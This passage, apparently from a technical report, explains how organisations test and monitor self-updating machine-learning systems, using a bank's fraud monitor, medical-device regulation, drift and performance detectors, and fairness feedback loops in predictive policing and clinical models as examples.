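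Suppose the bank keeps one day's payments and requires every new version to flag at least 95% of the 5,000 payments that the reference version flags. A new version can then drop at most 250 of those flags. If the reference version catches 400 of the day's 1,000 frauds, the new version must catch at least 150, even if all 250 dropped flags were frauds, so its recall on that day's payments cannot fall below 15%. This guarantee is weak, but it requires no new labels. If the bank instead compared each version with the previous night's, the guarantee would disappear after two nights, because the monitor could have dropped 500 of the original flags, including those on all 400 frauds.

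The initiative also suggests checking whether the parts of a model that produce refusals are still intact after each update, which could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist.

### Trial running and staged release

O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* argues that a developer who retrains a model to keep up with a changing world must test it on live data as well as on a fixed test set. A relatively safe way to do this is shadow deployment, in which the old and new versions receive the same live cases but the organisation acts only on the old version's outputs. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the kinds of evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for medical devices built on generative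 AI.

Trial running avoids one of the difficulties of measuring recall. Suppose the bank's old and new versions each flag 5,000 payments and agree on 4,750. Staff need to review only the 500 payments that just one version flagged, 250 from each, which takes two and a half days at the usual rate. If they find 20 frauds in the old version's 250 and 35 in the new version's, the new version caught 15 more frauds that day. The bank can choose between the versions without knowing how many frauds both missed. But it can't update the new version until staff finish, so it would have to refit the monitor weekly, say, instead of nightly.

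A trial run cannot reveal feedback loops, because nobody acts on the new version's outputs. The bank might next use a staged release, in which the new version handles 1% of payments, then perhaps 10%, and eventually all of them. This shows the effects of the new version's decisions while limiting the damage. But small stages produce little evidence. One per cent of the bank's traffic is 10,000 payments a day, of which about ten are fraudulent. A monitor with 40% recall would catch about four of them, and one with 30% recall about three. The bank would need weeks to tell that difference from chance, and longer to see a feedback loop that builds up over months. If a stage goes badly, the bank needs to roll back to the previous version.

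### Predetermined change control plans

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide when an update needs new approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new application. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

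The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected effects. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 edition, agency staff gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers in images. Its plan allows retraining to make the software faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer can release a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate directly to users, but needs a new application for a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that change.

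FDA staff also said that the manufacturer should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. This resembles the gate Feng and colleagues tested that compared updates only with the original. Such a comparison limits the total loss, but by itself it would let a manufacturer give up earlier improvements. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes stricter requirements for a real update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

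Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, and that 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for.

### Whether authorised devices learn continuously

FDA staff confirmed in the webinar that the agency's guidance covers devices that update automatically, and suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. However, *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising adaptive medical software, reports that marketed AI devices are generally locked after authorisation.

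The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin-dosing system that the FDA cleared in 2023, is a partial exception. It starts with only the user's body weight, and the agency says its algorithm "learns over time" to respond to that person's insulin needs, which makes it a self-updating system. But it starts learning afresh with each user, so a clinical trial can test the whole process, from the first dose to the adapted ones, in many people. The results then apply to later users who resemble the participants. A trial cannot repeat the learning process of a system that pools what it learns from all patients, because that process happens only once.

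China is stricter and does not allow medical devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that retrains a device on new data must submit the update for review if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing each update with the registered version guards against small losses that add up over several updates, although a small test may miss a real difference.

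Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance description must be. The EU's separate rules for medical devices have no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change control plans to those rules, but warns that such plans only help with changes a manufacturer can foresee.

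Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Read literally, this requirement fits the hospital example poorly. The first model's predictions were correct, and the loop began because the treatment worked.

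## Detecting changes in data and loss of performance

Between tests, an organisation has to notice problems itself. It can look for a change in the data or a loss of performance. A change in the data is easy to look for because it shows up in the cases the system receives. A loss of performance means the system gives more wrong answers, and detecting this normally requires comparing its answers with correct ones.

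Engineers often treat changes in data, known as drift, as a sign that a system's performance has fallen. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that drift serves as a proxy for performance because labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Relying on this proxy can cause false alarms and can also miss real losses of performance.

### Drift without loss, and loss without drift

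Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give an example of drift that did little harm. They trained a model on hospital records up to 2017 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly dropped over that time, even though the share of patients who died ranged from 2.95% to 4.50% and the number of patients in the data fell from about 19,000 in the first half of 2019 to about 7,400 in the second half of 2021.

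The opposite can happen at the bank. Suppose customers make 10,000 small transfers to new recipients every day, and the payment monitor flags none of them. Last year 10 of these transfers a day were fraudulent. This year 500 are, because criminals have adopted the method, but the number of transfers, their amounts and their times of day are the same. If the monitor still catches 400 frauds a day among other payments, its recall has fallen from 40% (400 out of 1,000) to 27% (400 out of 1,490), although nothing in the unlabelled payments has changed.

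### Why performance estimates need labels or assumptions

A better analysis of the same payments would not solve this problem, because a payment record can look the same whoever made the payment. If thieves made 1,000 of the million payments the bank received, the 5,000 that the payment monitor flagged could include 400 of the thieves' payments or none. The payment records, scores and flags could be identical in both cases.

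Recall is 40% in the first world and zero in the second. Any formula that estimates recall from only the payments, scores and flags gives the same result in both, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more payments doesn't help, because the two worlds could produce identical records for years.

Estimating performance without labels therefore requires an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. The bank might assume that fraud still looks as it did in the last labelled data, or that the model's confidence scores still match how often it is right. These assumptions are often reasonable, but unlabelled data can't confirm them. They are most likely to fail when criminals change their methods, which is when the bank most needs the estimate.

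### Two-sample tests and the population stability index

A two-sample test compares a baseline sample with a recent one and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, compares a single quantity, such as the amount paid. It finds the share of payments at or below each amount in both samples and measures the largest gap between the two shares. Another kind of test can handle many features at once. An analyst trains a classifier to tell baseline cases from recent ones, and if it does better than guessing on cases not used in training, the data have changed.

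These tests become extremely sensitive with large samples. If the bank compares 1,000 payments from each of two days, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap has to exceed about 6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If it compares a million from each, a gap of 0.2 points is enough, so almost any Tuesday will differ significantly from almost any Saturday.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which measures the size of a change. The analyst divides cases into categories and compares each category's share in the baseline, e, with its current share, a:

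PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose card payments were 80% of the total and transfers 20%, and the split is now 70% to 30%. The index is

(0.7 − 0.8) × ln(0.7 / 0.8) + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.013 + 0.041 = 0.054

That is below 0.1, the usual warning threshold, even though 100,000 payments a day have moved from one category to the other. A rise in transfers from 20% to 20.2% would be statistically significant at a million payments a day, but its PSI would be about 0.00002.

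The 0.1 threshold is a convention, unrelated to the number of frauds the bank misses. An extra 100,000 transfers could matter a lot if criminals prefer transfers. A December shopping season, however, might push the index well above 0.1 without doing any harm. The index also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. A surge in 900-euro transfers is hidden if a single category covers 500 to 5,000 euros.

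### CUSUM

The bank can track daily precision using the 200 randomly chosen flags that its staff review each day. If precision is normally 30%, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 3 points, so a reading of 26% is only weak evidence of a real drop. An alert set to trigger below 25% would be false on about one ordinary day in twenty.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence over several days. If x is the day's reviewed precision in per cent, the bank updates a running total S each day:

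new S = max(0, old S + (30 − x) − 5)

The 5 allows for ordinary variation, and the bank raises an alert when S reaches a limit, here 20. On a typical day x is near 30, so S falls by about 5 or stays at zero. If precision drops to 20%, S rises by about 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 points a day and reaches 20 after about four or five days.

Smaller losses take longer to detect. A drop to 24% adds only one point a day, so the alert comes after about 20 days. A drop to 26% is within the allowance and could easily go unnoticed for more than a year. The bank therefore has to base the allowance on the smallest loss it wants to detect. A lower alert limit would give faster alerts but also more false ones.

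A CUSUM alert can correctly detect a drop in precision even when the payment monitor has not got worse. The monitor always flags 5,000 payments, so if the police arrest a gang and fraud falls by a third, precision will drop from 30% to 20% while recall stays the same. The bank can partly check for this by running the reference version on the same payments and having staff review some of its flags too. If the reference version's precision has also dropped to 20%, the nightly updates are probably not the cause.

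### Adaptive windows

CUSUM requires the bank to know what value to expect, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) does not. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many different points into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages of the two parts. If they differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable, which makes the comparison more precise, and shrinks after a change.

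*Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on models that kept learning, using artificial streams of 90,000 cases with five changes each. In one stream with sudden changes, a CUSUM-type method called Page-Hinkley needed 249 cases on average to detect a change and raised one false alarm. ADWIN needed 320 cases and raised two. When the changes in that kind of stream were gradual, the delays grew to 2,060 cases for Page-Hinkley and 4,017 for ADWIN.

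Both methods tracked the models' errors. Some methods that monitored only the data reacted faster to the sudden changes but were much less reliable. One reacted after 86 cases but raised 113 false alarms, and another reacted after 149 and raised 190. A third reacted after 173 cases with no false alarms, but on a different stream it raised 53, against seven each for Page-Hinkley and ADWIN. The comparison favours the error-based methods because they received the right answer for every case immediately, whereas the bank gets 200 answers a day for a million payments.

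### Tests that allow constant checking

Checking for a loss of performance every day creates the same risk as testing one update after another. If the bank ran a separate test at the 5% level every day for a month in which nothing changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 79%.

Sequential tests solve this by using wider margins. They produce a range for the true error rate after every new result, and the ranges are wide enough that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true rate. The bank can then check as often as it likes and stop whenever it has seen enough, but it needs more evidence before raising an alert.

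*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test that combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases. At the bank, staff might review 200 random flags and find that 30% are fraud. A second model classes 35% of those same flags as fraud, and 32% of the other 4,800. Because the model's figure was five points too high on the reviewed flags, the bank subtracts five points from 32% and estimates precision at 27%. This correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is, and a good second model narrows its margin of error.

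In their main test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images that a model had to classify. At each step they had one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. The results were similar for a language model answering questions. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method that used only labelled data raised one at about step 530.

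The researchers allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays. Their test also tracks the average error since release, so it can be slow to detect a decline that follows a long period of good performance. If a system had a 5% error rate for 300 days and a 15% rate from then on, its average would take another 75 days to rise by two percentage points, and the alarm would come after that.

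### Estimates based on a model's confidence

Many models output a confidence score with each answer. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence each, about 900 should be right. The average confidence over recent cases therefore estimates accuracy without labels. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and remains so after the data change. Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of assumption is difficult to validate.

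*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) includes a test in which the assumption failed. The researchers trained one model on Telegram data from January and another on Reddit data from 2019, then ran both on data from later periods without updating them. For each period, they averaged the gap between the model's confidence and 100%, which can be read as an estimate of its error rate.

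| Data | Period | Error expected from confidence | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| Telegram | March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Telegram | May | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| Reddit | 2019 | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Reddit | 2021 | 26.3% | 31.8% |
| Reddit | 2023 | 26.8% | 34.5% |

The true error more than doubled in both cases, while the expected error rose by about three percentage points. The expected error still gave some indication of the trend on Reddit, where it never fell from one year to the next and the true error rose every year. But someone who saw only a rise from 24% to 27% would hardly have guessed how much the true error had grown. On Telegram, the expected error even fell slightly after March while the true error kept rising.

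The bank can't use this method directly because its payment monitor scores how unusual a payment is, and unusual payments aren't necessarily fraudulent. The bank would need fraud labels to turn the scores into probabilities of fraud, and new labels whenever the relation between unusualness and fraud changed.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to compare the deployed model with alternatives that fit the original data about equally well. If two models give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. When the alternatives disagree with the deployed model far more on new cases than on old ones, the original data are not enough to determine the right answers for the new cases, and the deployed model's answers there may be unreliable.

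As with stability under resampling, agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models can all make the same mistake. If every model learned from last year's data that small transfers are honest, they will all classify this year's small fraudulent transfers as honest.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, is a detailed example. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer builds a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single output. Averaging over the range gives the model's normal prediction, and random draws from it stand in for alternative models.
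2. **Calibrate.** The developer takes a random batch of cases from the original population, makes 5,000 sets of alternative predictions, and records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the normal predictions. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much disagreement is ordinary.
3. **Deploy.** The operator does the same calculation on a batch of new cases and raises an alert if the highest disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

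The method needs no labels after training, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data, which helps hospitals with strict privacy rules. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, about one ordinary batch in ten sets off a false alert, so a hospital that checked one batch a day would get about three false alerts a month.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M in three cases where they knew a model's performance had fallen. A model for diagnosing heart disease received data from patients at other hospitals, a photograph classifier received newly collected pictures of the same kinds of objects, and a cancer detector received tissue slides from another hospital. The table shows how often D3M raised an alert.

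| New cases in the batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 200 cases, D3M almost always detected the loss. With 50 or fewer, it did worse in six of the nine comparisons than Detectron, an older disagreement method that has to keep the training data and retrain models during use. A simple two-sample test, the classifier that tries to tell old cases from new, detected 98% of the heart disease batches with 50 patients but only 4% of the photograph batches of that size.

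D3M's main expected advantage is that it ignores harmless drift, and the hospital records from 2018 to 2021 support this. The model's performance changed little, and D3M raised few alerts, while the comparison methods raised more. In a second test on the same records, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, who were almost ten times as likely to die within 14 days. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

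### What D3M assumes and where it fails

Nguyen and colleagues' proof that disagreement reveals a loss of performance assumes that the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. This assumption rules out one of the two worlds, and it also rules out concept drift. In the example of the small transfers, the payments look the same as before, so the alternatives disagree no more than before and D3M raises no alert. The proof also requires that the difference between the new and old cases not be too large relative to the increase in disagreement.

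D3M can fail even when the assumption about right answers holds. If the deployed model was poorly trained, good alternative models may disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, so the disagreement on new cases doesn't stand out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a loss of performance then stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. Training the deployed model better makes this failure less likely.

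The reported detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and reported only those. They also chose the settings partly by how often they detected the loss of performance. A hospital could select runs by false-alarm rate on its own data, but it can't tune a method to detect a change that hasn't happened yet. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease batches of 50. The proofs apply to an ideal version of the method that searches all good alternative models, while the practical version samples from a limited range of them.

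The comparison by Neves and colleagues suggests that disagreement methods also depend on the kind of model. They used a different method from D3M, retraining copies of a group of models on deliberately reversed answers and measuring how much the members came to disagree. In the stream described earlier, this method detected sudden changes after 365 cases on average with neural networks and raised one false alarm. It took 2,025 cases with decision trees, which learn mainly by adding branches and seldom revise old ones. Trees are a common choice for tables of data such as payment records.

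An organisation that can get even a few labels should probably use those first. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, one labelled image per step was enough to detect the loss, while the label-free method failed with 15 unlabelled images per step. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) covers how to choose which cases to label when errors are rare. The general idea is to check some groups of cases more often than others and correct for this when estimating the error rate. For example, if staff are 20 times as likely to check a payment just below the threshold as one far below it, each fraud they find just below the threshold counts one-twentieth as much as one they find far below it.

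### Late labels

Labels often arrive long after the system has given its answer. Suppose thieves make 1,000 fraudulent payments every day, and customers report 20% of them within a week and 60% within 30 days. The bank will know of 200 of the fraudulent payments made a week ago and 600 of those made 30 days ago. A chart of known frauds by date of payment will slope downwards towards the present, and a manager may wrongly conclude that fraud is falling.

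The bank can correct for this by comparing payments at the same age, counting the frauds known 30 days after each payment and comparing that count with the one for earlier payments. The comparison is fair as long as customers report fraud at the same speed, but it is a month out of date. If the bank ran CUSUM on these figures, the alert would take about 35 days, instead of the four or five it took with staff reviews.

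Delayed alerts are a particular problem for a self-updating system. By the time the alert arrives, the payment monitor has refitted itself another 30 or so times, and the version that made the mistakes is no longer running. To find out whether the current version has the same fault, the bank needs to record which version scored each payment and keep the old versions. It can use staff reviews as a fast measure of performance and customers' reports, which are slower, to check whether the reviewers were right.

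### Labels altered by the action taken

An organisation can also change the outcome by acting on the system's answer. In the earlier hospital example, staff treated all 1,000 patients to whom the model had correctly given a 40% risk, and only 100 deteriorated. Comparing the predictions with these outcomes would make the model appear to overestimate the risk fourfold and would trigger a false alert.

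If overworked staff then stopped acting on the predictions, 400 of the next 1,000 patients would deteriorate. The same check would show performance improving to perfect, because care had got worse.

Recording each treatment helps here too, but only partly, because staff usually treat the patients who look most ill. The bank can more easily remedy the selective labels that blocked payments cause, because it can ask the customer whether they tried to make the payment.

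Retraining, too, affects later measurements. Naveed and colleagues list monitoring under intervention, including retraining, as an open problem in their November 2026 review.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Every check for change needs a baseline, and many organisations use recent data, such as the previous 30 days. Because this baseline moves, the check can miss a slow change, however large it becomes. Suppose transfers rise from 20% to 50% of the bank's payments over 300 days, by 0.1 percentage points a day. The PSI never exceeds 0.002 if the bank compares each day with the average of the previous 30, but if the comparison is with the first day, it passes 0.1 after about 140 days and reaches 0.42 by the end.

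A self-updating system shifts its own baseline. The payment monitor judges how unusual a payment is by comparing it with recent ones. As transfers become more common, the nightly refit gives them lower scores, so the average score can stay level while the payments change. The number of flags is fixed, so it doesn't reveal the change either.

The bank needs a reference version of the system that scores live payments alongside the current one, so that it can tell a change in the payments from a change in the system. It also needs a fixed test set, such as last year's confirmed frauds and the planted ones, to run through the current version after each refit. The bank has to keep these cases out of the nightly refit, or the payment monitor may learn to treat them as normal.

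Comparing versions of a model can also reduce the number of labels needed to check an update. Two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where their outputs differ. If they disagree on 0.05% of payments, their accuracy differs by at most 0.05 percentage points, whatever the right answers are. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method that approves an update without labels when this limit is low enough, and otherwise needs labels only for a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, it approved 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

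This limit applies to overall accuracy, which depends little on performance on rare events. In the earlier example, where the new version swaps 250 of the 5,000 flags for others, the two versions disagree on only 0.05% of payments, but recall could still fall from 40% to 15%. The comparison also measures the new version only against the old one, so the bank can't use it to detect a new type of fraud that both miss.

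Fixed baselines also go out of date. After a few years, a large gap between the current and reference versions may only show that the current one has adapted properly. Balachandran notes that fixed test sets can't reflect current traffic and become less useful with repeated use. The bank should therefore replace reference versions and test sets from time to time, but only by a deliberate, recorded decision. Before retiring a reference version, it should run the old and new reference versions on the same cases and keep the results. Otherwise each replacement can hide a small loss of performance, just as a nightly comparison would.

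A moving baseline is still useful for detecting sudden faults. If a data feed starts recording amounts in cents instead of euros, comparing its data with yesterday's will reveal the error immediately, without the seasonal differences that complicate a comparison with last year's.

### How much testing these methods have had

Most published monitoring tools come with little evidence that they work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in production, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. They found no formal evaluation in 45 of the 78, offline or controlled tests in 24, and an evaluation in live production in only nine.

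Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 were outside the academic literature, and most were websites for monitoring tools. Some sites reported thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs. These figures show that organisations use a tool, but not how many problems it detects or misses. The evidence is most limited for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

The field has also concentrated on detecting changes in data, which is easier than detecting loss of performance. Naveed and colleagues found that 18 sources offered ways to measure drift, although only nine described this as a problem. Fifteen sources described missing ground truth as a problem, but only eight offered something to address it. Changes in input data were among the properties that sources monitored most often, while only two sources monitored concept drift.

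The review covered only approaches that practitioners had built or used, so its counts do not describe academic research as a whole. Research methods such as D3M have often been tested more carefully, but mostly on stored data, where the researchers already had the right answers and could check every alert.

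## Detecting unequal treatment of groups

A system can pass every check described so far and still treat one group of people badly. If a group accounts for 2% of the bank's flags, a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate raises the overall rate by only 0.2 points. The bank therefore has to measure the group separately, which means deciding what quantity should be equal across groups and finding enough cases from a small group to measure that quantity.

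### Measures of equal treatment

Each common measure compares a different quantity across groups. All of them require the bank to know each person's group, but they differ in the labels they need.

| Measure | What should be equal | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | Share of all payments flagged | None |
| Equal error rates | Share of frauds missed, and share of honest payments flagged | Flagged and unflagged payments |
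| Equal precision | Share of flags that are correct | Flagged payments only |
| Equal calibration | How often a given risk score turns out right | Payments at every score |

Equal calibration requires a 30% risk to mean the same for men as for women, so it suits systems that output a probability. The payment monitor doesn't output probabilities, so the bank would compare precision between groups instead.

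These measures conflict when fraud is more common in one group than in another. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent in group A and 20 in group B. The monitor has equal error rates, flagging 40% of frauds and 1% of honest payments in both groups. In group A it makes 40 correct flags and 99 false ones, so its precision is 29%. In group B it makes 8 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 7%. The flag rates also differ, at 1.4% and 1.1%. To raise precision in group B to 29% without missing more fraud, the bank would have to cut the false flags there to about 20. The monitor would then flag honest payments five times as often in group A as in group B.

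The conflict disappears only if the fraud rates are equal or the monitor never flags an honest payment, so better engineering usually can't remove it. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls selecting a measure a policy choice. The bank has good reason to put equal false-alarm rates first if a false flag blocks someone's rent payment, but equal recall matters more if the main harm is undetected theft.

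### Bias in a system that only ranks or groups cases

If members of a small group behave differently from most people, an anomaly detector correctly ranks them as unusual, so it is not obvious that the detector can be biased.

Suppose a small group makes 4,000 of the bank's million daily payments, many of them transfers to relatives abroad. The monitor flags 100 of these payments, or 2.5%, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. This difference alone doesn't show bias, because fraud might be five times as common in the group. But suppose reviews show that 80% of the group's flags are wrong, against 70% for other customers. An unusual payment from this group is then weaker evidence of fraud, yet the bank treats every flag alike. The monitor flags about 2% of the group's honest payments and 0.34% of other customers'.

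A ranking can therefore be called biased for a particular use if the same rank is weaker evidence of what the user is looking for in one group than in another. A ranking that is biased for finding fraud could be harmless in a study of shopping habits. Similarly, a system that sorts people into clusters has no error rate until somebody acts on the clusters. If the bank gives one cluster extra checks, it can measure how often those checks find fraud in each group.

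Several researchers have found that anomaly detectors tend to treat groups unequally. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) explains that mainstream behaviour often means the majority's behaviour, so a detector may flag minorities more often. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that when the majority was much larger, most of the methods it examined wrongly flagged most normal minority cases as anomalies. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) found that the affected group depended on both the data and the algorithm in tests on face images. A bank therefore can't assume that a detector that was fair elsewhere will be fair to its own customers.

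Police already act on this kind of ranking. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol program that analyses number-plate records and flags vehicles as suspicious because of their travel patterns, so that officers can pull them over. In one reported case from September 2025, an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged. A long road trip is unusual, but it is very weak evidence of a crime.

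One remedy is a detector that flags every group at the same rate. *FairOD* (2020) presents one that is also designed to flag the truly high-risk cases within each group. Without that second goal, a detector could equalise the rates by flagging members of one group at random. Equal flag rates would still be the wrong target if fraud rates really differed between groups. *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble* (2021) instead compares the groups' average scores, which also requires no labels. But the bank flags only the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments, and two groups with the same average score can have very different shares of their payments in that range.

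### How unequal treatment grows after release

A system that was fair in testing can become unfair when the population changes. If the bank buys a rival with older customers, their ordinary payments may look unusual at first. Nightly refitting should reduce this problem as their payments accumulate, so self-updating can also make a system fairer.

Uneven data also cause unequal treatment, because a monitor has less information about customers whose payments arrive with missing details. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such under-reporting usually worsened disparities in real data and that standard methods for handling missing data usually failed to correct them.

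The system's own decisions can also create or widen a gap through a feedback loop. A well-known example is predictive policing, in which software directs patrols based on past crime records.

### Predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The model represents the crimes recorded in each area as balls in an urn, with one colour for each area. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area with more records therefore gets more visits, which produce more records.

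If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits each area gets settles at a random value influenced by the initial records. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, area B eventually gets almost every visit.

This loop can be very slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, a rough calculation suggests that the officer would have to record about 300,000 crimes before area B got twice as many visits as area A, which would take thousands of years. The loop is faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, using rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send nearly every patrol to the busier area, although only 56.7%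 of the crime happened there.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they don't depend on where the police are. If reports are accurate and count as much as police discoveries, the researchers' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct share. But when the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

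Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes before the software learns from them. If an area gets 90% of the visits, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there. In an area with 10% of the visits, they drop 10%. This brought the simulated patrols close to the true crime rates, but the method assumes that police discoveries and residents' reports both reflect actual crime.

Developers replied that the model didn't describe their products. PredPol said it used neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of a rival program said theirs relied on victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether using victims' reports solves the problem. They simulated crime in Bogotá using survey figures for each district. A model trained on reports predicted 20% of the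 true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, and 126% in Kennedy, where they reported 28%. Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the totals closer to the truth, but the model often still picked the wrong streets.

A fair evaluation also has to compare the software with what police would otherwise do. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's records to compare PredPol with two versions of hot spots policing, a simpler method based on crime density. The study simulated 300 days in eight scenarios. PredPol had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five scenarios and was the most accurate in seven. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under one version of hot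 spots policing and three under the other. The direction of PredPol's bias depended on the data, with patrols shifting towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records and mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes. The simulation ignored any effect of patrols on crime and treated the city's records as complete.

Field evidence suggests that patrols affect crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol and found that the extra police presence reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 targeted boxes (squares 500 feet wide). It also found suggestive evidence that the extra presence increased recorded traffic incidents. The loop can therefore lower or raise an area's future score. Successful patrols lower it if the software learns from burglaries, but patrols would raise it if the software learned from traffic offences.

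Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports an earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine how patrols concentrate after the algorithm has been used for a long time, so it is weak evidence against a feedback loop.

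### Fairness in repeatedly updated clinical models

Medical researchers call it fairness drift when a model's performance changes differently across groups. The most detailed study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records of 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. The researchers trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They compared the original models with updated versions every quarter until 2023. An ADWIN detector triggered an update when a model's calibration worsened for the whole population.

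The updates had inconsistent effects on fairness. The original pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating narrowed it almost to its initial size for readmission and partway for death, but did not change it for pneumonia.

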